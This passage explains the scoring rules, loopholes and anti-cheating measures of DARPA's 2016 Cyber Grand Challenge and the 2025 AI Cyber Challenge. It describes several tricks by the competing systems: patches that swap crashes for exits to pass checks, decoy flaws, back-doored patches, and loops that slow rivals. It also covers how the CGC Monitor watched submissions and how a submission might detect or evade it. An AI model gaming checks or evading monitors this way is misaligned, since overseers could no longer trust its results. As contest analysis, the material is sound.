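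Some flaws were hard because they were strange. In very rare cases, the C library can report the seconds of a time as 60 because of a leap second. The organisers added code to curl that looks up the seconds in a list with entries only for 0 to 59. Leap seconds do not normally show up this way, so they also had to add an extra option in the harness and an odd line that changes the time zone. To trigger the flaw, a machine had to compose a complete file-transfer session containing a file whose date fell exactly on a leap second. In AIxCC's *Dictionaries and leap seconds*, the organisers say they wanted a difficult flaw to pair with an easy one. This flaw was difficult, but few real projects would contain that combination of changes.

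The backdoors are harder to defend as realistic. They are pieces of code added to crash the program when it receives a particular value. Zhang and colleagues mention three that contained the word "flag", the traditional name for the prize in a hacking game, though a real attacker would be unlikely to label a backdoor. They also note that a machine could repair these three just by deleting them.

Allison's two backdoors in POI are easier to defend. Each shuts the program down when a spreadsheet contains a sheet with a certain name. He considered the repair entry-level, but a machine had to produce a valid Excel file to prove the flaw. One also had a real precedent, since early fuzzing of Tika had found an instruction that shut down the whole program. The organisers put both in a full scan, where they would blend into a large body of code.

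A more general objection is that a harness does part of the finder's work. Someone has already decided which parts of the program an outsider can reach, and written the code to reach them. This helped more in some cases than in others. With Wireshark, a machine still had to find the right harness among 47. In the third version of the curl puzzle, the harness made the task harder. A real server could send back what it received from curl, but the harness needs the server's replies in advance, so the machine had to predict what curl would calculate.

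Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest could require machines to write their own harnesses and handle any build system. The organisers have released SHERPA, a tool in AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* that generates harnesses for the places where an attacker's data enters a program.

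## Scoring attack and defence in 2016

Once DARPA had programs for the Cyber Grand Challenge, it needed a way to turn each machine's attacks and patches into a single score. Price, Zhivich and colleagues designed one, and their paper *House Rules* (2018) describes the method and how the machines responded to it.

They had four aims. The scoring had to be fair, so the rules could not favour or forbid any method of finding and fixing flaws, although a wasteful patch could still lose points. Teams should gain nothing by colluding. The pressures on a machine should resemble those on real security products, so that industry could use the results. Computers had to do all the judging, because there would be too many submissions for experts to examine.

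### The formula

The qualifier and the final used the same basic formula for each program:

```
score = availability × security × evaluation
```

The availability score depends on whether the machine's version of the program still works and how much slower it runs. The security score depends on whether that version resists attacks, and the evaluation score depends on whether the machine has a working attack of its own.

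Price and colleagues multiplied the three terms to signal that all of them mattered equally and that excelling at one would not be enough to win. In practice the terms were not equal, because availability ran from 0 to 1 while evaluation never fell below 1. A bad patch could therefore reduce a program's score to zero, while a failed attack only meant missing a bonus.

### Measuring availability

Availability was the lower of a program's function and performance scores. The function score depended on the share of functional tests the program passed, and it fell faster than that share. In the qualifier, each program underwent at least 1,000 tests.

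The performance score compared the machine's replacement program with the organisers' own patched version. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* gives approximate formulas for competitors to use:

```
time overhead   = new time / reference time − 1
memory overhead = ½ × (new peak / reference peak
                       + new faults / reference faults) − 1
size overhead   = new file size / reference file size − 1
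```

"Peak" is the most memory the program holds at once, and "faults" are roughly the occasions on which it touches a new page of memory. Only the worst overhead counted, after DARPA had divided the one for file size by four. Small overheads were free:

| Free overhead | Qualifier | Final |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running time | 10% | 5% |
| Memory | 10% | 5% |
| File size | 40% | 20% |

Suppose a patch makes a program 4% slower, increases its memory use by 3% and enlarges its file by 30%. Only a quarter of the file-size increase counts, but at 7.5% it is still the worst of the three. The patch would have lost no points in the qualifier but would have lost some in the final, for which DARPA tightened the allowance to 5%. DARPA made the change to match what industry expects of a security product, citing the rules of a Microsoft contest for new defences.

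Beyond the allowance, the score fell faster than the overhead rose, and in the qualifier it reached zero at 100% overhead. Competitors complained that the limits were too severe for such small programs. If a program uses ten pages of memory, one extra page is a 10% increase. DARPA replied that a human expert had produced a working patch for every program, so the machines only had to match a defence known to exist.

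### Security and collusion in the qualifier

The machines did not attack one another in the qualifier. DARPA instead ran two sets of proofs against each replacement program. The reference proofs came from the challenge authors, and the consensus proofs came from the other entrants. If R is the share of reference proofs that the program blocked, and C is 1 if it blocked every consensus proof and 0 otherwise, then

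```
security = 0                  if R = 0
security = 1 + (R + C) / 2    otherwise
```

A program that blocked three of four reference proofs but did not block a rival's proof would score 1 + (0.75 + 0) / 2 = 1.375. The evaluation score was 2 if the machine's own proof worked against the original program and 1 otherwise.

The qualifier was open to many teams over the internet, and the designers worried that one team might register others under false names. DARPA published a list of ways to cheat with such accomplices, which explains much of the scoring formula. Accomplices could hide flaws in their own replacement programs and tell the main team how to trigger them, so a proof in the qualifier counted only against the original program. They could also put a secret marker in all their proofs, letting the main team block the attacks by rejecting any input that contained it. DARPA therefore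 limited the consensus part to half a point and gave nothing for it unless the program also blocked a reference proof.

The draft rules DARPA released for public comment did not include that last condition. A machine that found a flaw but returned the program unpatched would have scored 2 under the draft, half the maximum, instead of the 0 it scored under the final rules.

Another scheme, which a team could carry out alone, was to submit thousands of inputs that all overflow the same buffer. A person would have had to judge which inputs exposed different flaws, but the rules required computers to do all the judging, so DARPA accepted only one proof per program.

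The qualifier's scoring still had a loophole. A proof was any input that made the program crash in a way typical of memory corruption. Team Shellphish examined the published patches and found that at least one team that qualified had replaced each crashing instruction with a call to exit. These patches earned defence points because the program exited instead of crashing. The functional tests would catch such a patch only if ordinary use of the program reached the same instruction.

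### Two proofs for the final

In the final, a machine earned credit for an attack only if it showed that it could do something an attacker would want, so an ordinary crash earned nothing. DARPA accepted two kinds of proof.

For a Type 1 proof, the attacking machine and the referee first agreed on two numbers. The attack then had to crash the program at the address given by one number, while one of the processor's general-purpose registers (small stores used for calculation) held the other. An attacker who can choose the address from which a program continues can usually make it run their own code. Type 1 therefore represented remote code execution, in which an attacker takes control of a program over a network.

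The overflow in `handle`, the example from the first section, could have provided such a proof. DECREE allowed code to run on the stack, so the long message could have carried a few instructions that set the register and jumped to the agreed address.

A Type 2 proof leaked four bytes from a program's secret page. The leak represented the theft of secrets such as passwords or encryption keys, which is what made Heartbleed dangerous. The page's contents changed each time the program started, so a machine could not reuse bytes from an earlier leak.

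A machine could have DARPA launch its proof up to ten times a round against each rival's copy of a program, which helped if the attack was unreliable, and there was no penalty for failure. One machine guessed at the secret bytes when it had no working attack, and one of its guesses was right. The page has 4,093 places where a run of four bytes can start, and there are about 4.3 billion possible runs, so a guess should succeed about once in a million tries. Even a machine that guessed at every opportunity throughout the final would have had less than a one in ten chance of a single success.

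The same machine may have lost more than it gained. At least twice, it replaced a working attack with guesses that failed.

### Scoring the final

The final had 96 rounds, and DARPA scored every program in play in every round. Security was now 2 if no rival's proof had worked against the machine's copy in that round, and 1 if at least one had. Evaluation depended on how many of the six rivals the machine hit:

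```
evaluation = 1 + rivals hit / 6
```

DARPA had ruled out this kind of bonus in the qualifier because it feared accomplices. The final had only seven teams, and DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) required each to demonstrate its machine during a site visit beforehand.

DARPA multiplied the result by 100. If a machine's copy of a program worked perfectly, no rival broke it, and the machine broke the copies of two of its six rivals, the machine earned 1 × 2 × (1 + 2/6) × 100 ≈ 267 points for that program in that round. If a rival broke the machine's copy, the score dropped to 133. The maximum was 400.

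Reference proofs no longer counted. Price and colleagues expected machines to keep changing their programs in response to attacks, and proofs written for the original versions would probably have stopped working after the first round. The change had a large effect on which strategies paid, as their own examples show. In these examples patches and attacks work perfectly, and the final has only two teams, one of which does nothing:

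| Strategy | Qualifier | Final | Idle rival in the final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced attack and defence | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Defence only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |

These values are before the multiplication by 100 and leave out the points lost by installing a patch. In the qualifier, a machine had to defend a program to score at all. In the final, a machine that did nothing earned 2 per program in each round, or 1 if a rival had a working attack. Attacking without defending was as good as doing both, provided the rival could not copy the attack from the network traffic and send it back.

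This fits poorly with DARPA's 2014 rules, which said that a successful machine would mitigate all vulnerabilities in its software. A machine in the final lost nothing by ignoring a flaw that its rivals could not exploit. The blogger fuzyll calculated that an idle machine would have finished third. In *the only winning move* (2016), fuzyll traces the problem to the missing reference proofs and asks how a contest can test whether machines patch flaws if it does not score them on the flaws the organisers already know about.

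Price and colleagues agree that reference proofs might have given the machines more reason to patch. But bringing them back without rewarding superficial changes would have been hard. In the qualifier, where the proofs were fixed, Team Shellphish found that merely rearranging a program's memory was extremely effective, because an attack depends on where things are in memory. Unlike a fixed proof, a live opponent could adjust its attack to the new layout, so live attacks were a better test of whether a patch was any good.

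### The price of a patch

Rivals could also inspect each other's patches. DARPA called this consensus evaluation, and it worked on a fixed timetable:

| Round | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| n | The machine submits a replacement program |
| n + 1 | The program is offline and scores zero, and rivals can download the replacement |
| n + 2 | The replacement goes into service |

An attack took only one round to take effect, so a rival that studied the replacement quickly enough during round n + 1 could attack it as soon as it entered service. The designers wanted to discourage patches that worked only if nobody examined them, and to imitate real networks, where downtime is expensive.

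Price and colleagues do not work out when a patch was worth a round at zero, but the answer follows from the formula. Suppose T rounds remain after the offline round, and that without a patch there is a chance p in each round that a rival breaks the program. Suppose also that the patch is perfect and that the machine earns no attack points. The expected scores over the T + 1 rounds are then

```
with the patch:     200 × T
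without the patch:  (200 − 100p) × (T + 1)
```

The patch raises the expected score only if p is greater than 2 / (T + 1). With 20 rounds left after the offline one, the threshold is 9.5%, and with 10 left it is 18%. If an attack is certain to succeed in every round, the patch raises the score as long as at least two rounds remain after the offline one. Attack points would not change the threshold if they stayed the same from round to round, since they would multiply the totals with and without the patch equally.

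If the patch lowers availability from 1 to 0.95, the break-even chance with 20 rounds left doubles from 9.5% to 19%. But this calculation covers only the machine's own score. With a good patch, each rival that was breaking the program also loses up to 33 points a round.

Because the machines proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 programs, Price and colleagues conclude that waiting for a successful attack before patching would have been better. A rough calculation supports them. A machine that patched all 82 in advance would have lost 200 points on each, or 16,400 in total. A machine that waited might have scored half for two rounds and then taken the program offline for a round to patch it, losing about 400 points for each program under attack. Even if rivals had broken its copies of all 20, it would have lost about 8,000 points.

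But the teams could not know in advance that so few attacks would succeed. Waiting also requires a machine to detect that it has been attacked. DARPA notified each machine when one of its programs crashed and gave it most of the network traffic, but a program can leak secret bytes without crashing.

### How the machines patched

Price and colleagues describe the habits of three teams without naming them. Team A generally patched a program only after a rival had exploited it, which was close to the best policy. But it kept the patch even when DARPA reported that the program no longer worked, because the team had at the last minute removed the code for handling such reports.

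Team B replaced all but three of its programs, whether or not anyone had attacked them, and went back to the original if the replacement scored badly. Sometimes it withdrew a good patch because another program on the same computer was using so much processor time that everything ran slowly. Team C replaced about half of its programs, also regardless of attacks, and usually responded to a bad score with a new patch.

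Some of the caution about patching came from DARPA's secrecy. DARPA had published the qualifier's overhead curve, but for the final it disclosed only the free allowance. Instead, it let teams test their patches in practice games against a "sparring partner", partly to stop them from designing their machines around the scoring. Team Shellphish found that its measurements differed from DARPA's by about 10% for the same programs, twice the free allowance for time and memory. DARPA's figures also varied between rounds. According to the team, this caused "an astonishing amount of uncertainty regarding patching". Price and colleagues accept that they were too secretive and that some teams misunderstood what DARPA was measuring.

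The designers also intended the overhead limits to penalise generic defences, which add checks throughout a program without identifying the flaw, but the limits failed to do this. The designers were more interested in machines that could find and correct the faulty code. They did not ban generic defences because that would have been unfair under their own principles.

The programs were so small that even a good patch might exceed the limits, so DARPA padded each one with an embedded PDF document and a useless calculation over its contents. Teams that noticed the padding during testing could remove it and use the freed resources for generic defences. Many of the replacement programs in the final used less memory or processor time than the ones they replaced.

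### Filters, loops and traps

Each machine could also install filters, which inspected the traffic to its programs and could block suspected attacks. The designers expected teams to move work from their programs into the filters to avoid the overhead penalty, so they measured the total time each test took, including any delay in the filter. Most teams avoided filters because they could not predict the resulting penalty. Before the final, one competitor had complained that a demanding filter slowed every program on its computer. DARPA answered that real defenders face the same problem.

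Only two teams used filters, according to Team Shellphish. Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round* names DeepRed and TECHx. Their simple filters cut off connections containing data that looked like a reference to the secret page. This could stop some Type 2 proofs but no Type 1 proofs.

One team also exploited the measurement of total time. After its attack had scored, it used its control of the rival's program to start an endless loop, which wasted processor time on the rival's computer. This could slow the rival's other programs, making the cause hard to trace. DARPA stopped any program after 15 seconds, but a machine could launch the attack ten times a round. Price and colleagues call it "a clever hack" but did not check whether it affected anyone's score. It could have worked, since at least two teams had badly slowed their own programs with faulty patches.

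The designers advise against using total time in future contests because it varies with network conditions and with how the operating system schedules programs. The variation matters most for programs that finish quickly. DARPA got repeatable results only after moving its contest infrastructure from Linux to FreeBSD and tuning it carefully.

Consensus evaluation had little of the intended effect. The designers hoped machines would find mistakes in one another's patches, but saw no evidence that any machine exploited a flaw a rival had accidentally introduced. Team Shellphish considered the patched programs too dangerous to study closely, since a rival could add code that crashed or overloaded the tools examining them. It ran its heavy analysis only on the original programs.

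One team set a trap for rivals inspecting its replacement programs by putting an obvious buffer overflow in most of them. The programs could reach the overflow when run in ordinary analysis tools, but not on the computers used for the final. Several rivals wasted attacks on it.

The rules also allowed a machine to use a rival's patched program as its own, as Legitimate Business Syndicate pointed out to players in that year's DEF CON game, which used the same format. Several teams therefore hid back doors in their patches so they could break into any machine that copied them. No machine in the final copied a program with a back door.

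## Scoring proofs, patches and reports in 2025

For the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers based the scoring on developers' time. According to Zhang and colleagues, they rewarded submissions that would save a project's developers work and penalised those that would waste it. In the final, a machine could earn points in four ways:

| Submission | What the machine sends | Points if correct | Points if wrong |
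| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that makes the program fail | 1 to 2 | 0 |
| Patch | A change to the source code | 3 to 6 | 0 |
| SARIF verdict | "Correct" or "incorrect", for a flaw warning | 0.5 to 1 | 0 |
| Bundle | A claim that two or three of these concern the same flaw | Up to 7 | Down to −7 |

A patch earned the most points because it fixes a vulnerability, while a proof only shows that one exists. A verdict on a SARIF report earned the fewest, partly because judging whether such a report is correct is somewhat subjective. Systems had to give a reason for each verdict, but only the verdict was scored. A system that always answered "correct" would have been right about eight of the 13 reports.

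A machine that immediately proved a flaw, patched it and linked the proof and patch in a bundle earned 12 points, 4 of them for the bundle. If the organisers also sent out a SARIF report about that flaw, the maximum was 16.

### A crash was enough

A proof consisted of input bytes, the name of the harness to receive them, and the sanitizer to compile into the program. It counted if the input reliably crashed the program. Running out of time or memory also counted, according to *Two-year Recap* (lkmidas, 2025), an account by a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug. A proof earned points only if the fault was in the project, not just in the harness.

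The semifinal had been stricter. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) required a proof to trigger a specified sanitizer and required the machine to name the change that had introduced the flaw.

The AI Cyber Challenge did not require a working exploit. In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge final, a machine had to control which address a program executed next or steal secret bytes from its memory. In 2025, it was enough to make Wireshark write four bytes to memory it had already freed, although an attacker would need to do much more to take over a computer that way. This rule suits the aim of helping developers, who can usually start repairing a flaw once they can reproduce the crash, but it means that the points do not measure how well a machine could break into systems.

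### The price of waiting

Proofs, patches and verdicts lost value steadily, down to half at the deadline. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the formula:

```
value = full points × (0.5 + time left / (2 × time allowed))
```

A full scan lasted 12 hours and a delta scan six, so a patch lost a quarter of a point per hour in a full scan and half a point in a delta scan. For a SARIF verdict, the clock started when the organisers sent out the report.

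This left room for careful testing. Suppose a machine has a patch early in a full scan, and the patch has an 80% chance of being right. Another hour of testing is worthwhile if it raises that chance to 84%.

### The price of being wrong

The organisers multiplied a machine's total for each challenge by an accuracy factor. If r is the share of its counted submissions that were accurate, then

```
accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)^4
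```

The fourth power makes the penalty tiny at first and severe later:

| Accurate submissions | Points lost |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 75% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 10% | 66% |

Some failed or redundant submissions did not count at all:

| | Accurate | Inaccurate | Ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof | Crashes the program | Does not reproduce | Repeats a flaw the machine has already proved |
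| Patch | Chosen for scoring | Does not apply or build, fixes no known flaw, or duplicates another patch | Builds but fails the functional tests |
| SARIF verdict | Last verdict, if right | Wrong, or replaced by a later one | – |
| Bundle | All links right | Any link wrong, or a duplicate | – |

DARPA ignored patches that failed only the functional tests because human developers also revise patches that fail a project's automatic tests. Some machines might have been unable to run the tests themselves.

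The organisers welcomed extra proofs of the same flaw because they could use them to test patches. But only the last proof of each flaw earned points, and later proofs were worth less, so sending duplicates slightly lowered a machine's score. lkmidas writes that 42-b3yond-6ug preferred not to send duplicates for this reason.

Duplicate patches worried the team more. The final ruling on them came after the third rehearsal, and the team wrote two new components shortly before the deadline to filter them out. But a machine that had earned all 12 points for a flaw lost only about 0.05 points for one duplicate patch. The team later lost most of its patch points because of a bug in submitting patches, and that bug may have been in the new components.

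### Bundles

A bundle saves a developer from having to work out which patch belongs to which crash. Its value was the sum of the links it contained:

| Link | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Proof and patch | Half their combined value |
| Proof and SARIF report | 1 |
| Patch and SARIF report | 2 |

If any link in a bundle was wrong, the whole bundle counted as negative. A machine could revise or delete its bundles until the deadline. Bundles lost value over time only because the proofs and patches in them did.

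Zhang and colleagues give −7 as the lowest possible score for a bundle. Under the text of DARPA's guide, the lowest was −4, because a bundle with any wrong link earned no points for linking a SARIF report. A machine could lose 4 points only if it put a full-value proof and a full-value patch into a bundle with a wrong link, such as a link to a SARIF report about a different flaw.

The most common mistake, a bad patch, lost fewer points. Zhang and colleagues found that it caused seven of the eight wrong bundles in the final. A bad patch has no value, so under the guide's formula a bundle that linked one to a proof lost only half the proof's value, or at most one point.

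### One challenge worked through

Suppose a delta scan contains one flaw and the organisers send no SARIF report. The machine has six hours. It finds a proof quickly, submits a patch that does not work, replaces it halfway through and then bundles the proof with the good patch:

| Time | Submission | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0:36 | Proof | 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 |
| 2:00 | Wrong patch | 0 |
| 3:00 | Correct patch | 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 |
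| 3:05 | Correct bundle | ½ × (1.9 + 4.5) = 3.2 |
| | Total | 9.6 |

Three of the four submissions are accurate, so the accuracy factor is 1 − 0.25^4, or about 0.996. The machine scores 9.56 points, 0.04 fewer than it would have without the wrong patch.

Suppose that the machine bundles its proof with the wrong patch and never finds a better one. The proof alone would have earned 1.9 points, but the bundle takes away 0.95, which leaves 0.95. Only one of the three submissions is accurate, which reduces the score to 0.76.

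Bundling was still worth the risk. When the patch was submitted halfway through, as in this case, adding the bundle raised the expected score if the patch had more than about a one in four chance of being right.

### How the organisers judged a patch

The organisers first applied the patch on its own to the original source code and built the program. Then they ran the functional tests, which could include the project's own tests and others the organisers had written. After the deadline, they ran the proofs. To count as fixing a flaw, a patch had to stop every team's proofs of that flaw and the challenge authors' proofs.

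In terms of the function `handle` from the first section, a machine might prove the overflow with a 40-byte message and submit this patch:

```c
    if (len >= 40) return;
```

The patch stops the machine's own proof and would probably pass the functional tests. But the buffer holds only 16 bytes, so a rival's 20-byte message still overflows it and the patch fails. Trail of Bits noted in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) that the rule favoured patches that fixed the root cause over ones that only filtered out a particular input.

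The test's reliability depended on the proofs available. The organisers had at least one proof of their own for every planted flaw, but a zero-day might have only one, from a single team. If nobody had proved a zero-day, a correct patch for it earned nothing and counted as inaccurate, because the organisers had no known flaw to match it to.

Some bad patches also stop every proof from working. Team Atlanta gives the example of wrapping the entry point of a Java program in code that catches every error, which hides the crash and leaves the flaw in place. The team therefore calls a patch that passes its checks only "likely correct".

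People also reviewed patches. In its guide, DARPA promised further reviews of their "quality and integrity" after the round, which might involve humans. lkmidas writes that the organisers assessed patches manually, and Zhang and colleagues' chart of the results marks some patches as having failed manual validation. The guide gives no standard for the reviewers to apply. They had reason to look closely, because when Zhang and colleagues tried two patching agents on the same flaws outside the contest, over a third of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong.

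The scoring departed from the principle of saving developers' time in one respect. A patch earned at most 6 points however many flaws it fixed, and when patches overlapped, the organisers preferred the more specific ones. Five separate patches for the five nearly identical errors in shadowsocks-libev could therefore earn 30 points, while one patch for all five could earn only 6, even though a maintainer might well prefer to review the single patch.

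### The semifinal's flaw

In the 2024 semifinal, a system could score for a patch only if it had itself proved the flaw, which gave the organisers an input on which to test every patch. *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024), by Trail of Bits, describes draft rules that already required a patch to accompany a proof and stop the sanitizer from reporting an error.

The rule disadvantaged machines that wrote good patches but were weak at finding flaws. According to lkmidas, the teams together found 22 of the 59 planted flaws, so no team could score points for patching the other 37.

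For the final, the organisers no longer required teams to prove a flaw before patching it, and they tested patches on every team's proofs. A developer benefits from a good patch no matter who found the flaw. In shadowsocks-libev, three systems patched errors that they had not proved. Some had recognised the same mistake in several places in the function and fixed every instance together.

The draft scoring rules for the semifinal included a small bonus for patches that passed a linter, which checks code style. DARPA removed it before the event so that teams would focus on finding and fixing flaws. The final's formula had no such bonus either, although maintainers care whether a patch is readable.

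### Compared with 2016

In 2016, DARPA multiplied the scores for availability, security and attack, so a machine earned nothing on a program that its patch broke. In 2025, the organisers added the points for each submission, so a machine with a broken patch kept almost all its points for the proof. Machines could therefore specialise, but doing so limited their scores. Without SARIF reports, a machine that only proved flaws could earn at most a sixth of the maximum, and one that only patched them could earn at most half.

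Adding points also removed the reward for doing nothing. An idle machine would have come third in 2016 but scored zero in 2025.

The 2025 machines did not attack each other, but they could affect each other's scores. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that one team's proof could defeat another team's patch and lower that team's accuracy. This competition was much weaker than in 2016. A machine could not see its rivals' patches, gained no points by defeating them and had to submit its proofs before the organisers tested any patches against them. Any extra proofs it submitted were also used to test its own patches.

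Teams lost no points for slow patches in 2025. The 2016 final had penalised patches that made a program more than 5% slower, but this time DARPA only considered recognising patches that had little effect on performance, without awarding points for them.

In the 2016 final, a failed attack carried no penalty, but in 2025 a proof that did not work reduced the machine's accuracy. The penalty did little to discourage an occasional guess, since one wrong patch alongside three correct submissions lowered a machine's score for that challenge by 0.4%, but nine wrong patches with one correct proof lowered it by two-thirds. Theori sent bursts of wrong submissions on a few challenges and dropped from second place to third because of the penalty.

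## Running the contests and checking for cheating

Both scoring systems relied on the teams having equal resources and on nobody helping a machine once play had begun. In 2016 DARPA put identical computers on a stage in Las Vegas and cut them off from the outside world. For the 2025 final it paid for each team to rent computers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, then locked the teams out when the round opened.

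### The hall in 2016

Advanced HPC, which supplied the hardware, built eight racks, including a spare. Each rack weighed about a ton, could draw 22 kilowatts and held 64 computers. Each computer had two 2.5 GHz Intel Xeon processors, 256 GB of memory and two 1 TB disks, so each team's rack had 128 processors and 16 TB of memory.

The teams installed their software remotely. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Event Information for Finalists* (2016), their remote access would end at 3 pm on 3 August, the day before the final. The connection might fail earlier, when DARPA moved the racks onto the stage, so every machine had to be ready to compete before the move. DARPA also warned that it might start several competitions after the disconnection, only one of them real, without signalling to the machines which one.

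Forensic Focus' *CGC Monitor*, the transcript of a talk by Timothy Vidas and Michael Thompson, who both worked on the contest, describes how the racks were isolated. A gap separated the stage from the floor so that nobody could run a hidden network cable to the racks. Referees could cross the gap, but not with phones. A robot carried data out on optical discs, and nothing came back in. According to *Lights, Not Las Vegas Style, August 4th, noon PDT*, a dispatch from the hall, the electricians had to leave all their cables in view.

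If a rack failed badly, the referees could try to reinstall the team's software from a sealed disc without the team's help. Everyone who built or refereed the contest was to sign a document certifying that the machines had played alone.

Play began at 9 am in front of 5,000 empty seats, and by noon the machines were in round 29, having averaged a little over six minutes a round. At that pace, the final's 95 rounds, by Team Shellphish's count, would take about ten hours, which fits the first of DARPA's three figures for its length. The audience arrived in the afternoon and watched a sped-up replay that caught up with the live contest at the end.

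### One interface for every move

In older hacking contests, teams often connected to the same network and attacked each other directly. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, every patch, filter and attack went to DARPA's computers through a program called the Team Interface. DARPA installed the patches and launched the attacks itself, so it controlled their timing and had a record of every submission.

Each machine had two cables. One carried its requests to the interface and the replies. The other ran one way and delivered a copy of the traffic reaching the machine's own programs. From these, Team Shellphish explains, a machine could learn the following:

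| | About itself | About its rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patched programs and filters | Yes | Yes |
| Overhead and failed tests | Yes | No |
| Crashes | Yes | No |
| Network traffic | Most of it | No |
| Whether its attacks worked | Yes | No |
| Total score each round | Yes | Yes |

Up to 30 programs could be in play at once, each for at least ten rounds. Changing a program's filter took that program offline for a round, as patching it did.

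A patch took effect two rounds after the round in which a machine submitted it. Rounds lasted six minutes, so the wait was between six and twelve minutes. DARPA had wanted to cut the time to fix a flaw from days to seconds, but in the final a machine that patched in ten seconds gained no advantage over one that took two minutes if both submitted their patches in the same round.

### The CGC Monitor

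DARPA had invited some of the world's best hackers to send it programs that it would run on its own computers. A submission that took over one of these computers might have forged its own successes or sabotaged a rival. Thompson and Vidas (2018) give the prize pool as up to $6.75 million, which matches the final's $3.75 million in prizes plus $750,000 for each of the four finalists from the open track. The money was also public, so the government wanted evidence that the winners had earned it.

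DARPA chose the versions of its operating systems' kernels (the core part of an operating system) months before the final and kept to them, even though this made security updates awkward. It feared that someone might slip a flaw into a later version once the contest was public. Anyone who could predict the contest's random numbers could also game it, so DARPA generated them by combining inputs from itself and all the teams so that no single party could choose the result.

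To check the submissions themselves, Thompson and colleagues built the CGC Monitor using Simics, a program that simulates entire computers, including the processor and the operating system. According to Intel's *Simics Software Automates Cyber Grand Challenge Validation*, each simulation contained three machines: one to launch attacks, one to apply filters and one to run the programs under attack. The Monitor ran the teams' submissions in this copy of the contest while the scored version ran on real hardware.

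A simulator can stop at any instruction and inspect the whole memory. The Monitor itself was outside the simulated machines, so a submission could not find it there and switch it off. It watched for four things while a team's code was running:

| Warning sign | What it could mean |
| --- | --- |
| The kernel returns to a place that did not call it | An attacker is chaining together fragments of the kernel's own code |
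| The kernel's page tables change | A submission is trying to gain access to protected memory |
| A process's credentials change | A submission is giving itself an administrator's rights |
| Kernel code runs that should be idle | A submission has diverted the kernel |

During the final, the Monitor ran on 32 servers with several simulations on each. It found no attempt to subvert the contest.

That is good evidence against an attack on the kernel, but it does not rule out every kind of cheating. The endless loop that one team started in its rivals' programs, described in an earlier section, would have triggered none of the four alarms. Another team's decoy flaws could be reached in ordinary analysis tools but not on the contest's computers, so submissions could sometimes detect where they were running. In principle, a malicious submission could have run harmlessly in the simulator, though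 Intel's detailed model of the processor would have made the simulator harder to detect.

### Running the attacks backwards

The Monitor was also useful after the final. A successful attack shows that a program has a flaw but not where it is, and the machines' patches didn't help locate the flaws because most were generic defences. Thompson therefore adapted the simulator so that an analyst could work backwards from the moment of the attack, for example to find which instruction had corrupted a register.

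The simulator saves many snapshots as it runs forward. To go back, it restores an earlier one and runs forward again to the point the analyst wants.

The final's 82 programs contained 109 deliberate flaws, and the machines broke 20 of the programs. According to Forensic Focus, half of these successes were not what the programmers had intended. Six used flaws that the programmers did not know about, and four used a deliberate flaw in an unexpected way. The machines broke two programs through the same accidental flaw in a shared library. When several machines broke the same program, they all used the same flaw in basically the same way.

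### Why identical programs got different measurements

DARPA could not make a program take the same time on every run, even though it could make it execute the same instructions. Team Shellphish reports that the measured overhead of identical, unpatched programs differed significantly between teams.

One reason is that each team's programs shared a computer. If a team installed a slow patch on one program, its other programs got less processor time. Filters had the same effect. Two teams could therefore run exactly the same program under quite different conditions.

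The programs were also small and quick. If a test takes 20 milliseconds, the 5% overhead allowed without penalty is one millisecond, and a brief delay in the network or the operating system can use that up.

Shellphish found its own measurements so unreliable that its machine did not test the speed of its patches during the final. The machine installed each patch and waited for DARPA's figures, by which time the installation had already taken the patched program offline for a round.

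### From a sandbox to the cloud

The AI Cyber Challenge also began with tight restrictions. In the 2024 semifinal, every system ran on a fixed set of virtual machines and could reach language models only through DARPA's proxy, a relay that allowed only approved models. DARPA banned custom models, partly to find out what the AI companies' general models could do.

With only seven teams left to support, the organisers could allow far more freedom in the final:

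| | 2024 semifinal | 2025 final |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenges | 5 | 53, including 5 unscored |
| Time for each | 4 hours | 6 or 12 hours |
| Computers | Fixed virtual machines | Anything $85,000 could rent on Azure |
| Language models | $100 per challenge | $50,000 for the whole round |
| Custom models | Banned | Allowed with approval |
| Practice | Sample challenges | Three unscored rounds |

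The model budget works out at about $940 per challenge, nine times the semifinal's. Teams also had $100,000 of Azure credit for development.

Before the round opened, each team had to set up its system on Azure, and the system had to report that it was healthy. The organisers then revoked the team's access and sent the challenges to the system over a private connection. The system sent back its proofs, patches and other submissions the same way. According to Zhang and colleagues, the round lasted 142.7 hours and had seven phases, each with several challenges sent out together.

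A system that exceeded either budget would score nothing for anything it submitted afterwards. No team used up either allowance:

| Team | Azure | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | $21,100 |
| Theori | $20,300 | $11,500 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | $63,200 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 |
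| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 |

Together the teams spent about $355,000 of a possible $945,000. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the results ceremony, gives a similar total of $359,000 and counts 1.9 million queries to language models. Some systems had stopped working long before the end, and Shellphish had set its model budget incorrectly, so the low spending does not prove that the budgets were too generous.

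### Policing the 2025 final

Teams set up the computers that ran their 2025 systems, so people might have tried to help the systems from outside. DARPA restricted the systems' internet access to the contest's interface, the approved language models and whatever they needed to build the challenges. It also required each system to match a published version of its code in a repository that the organisers controlled, and promised audits after the round.

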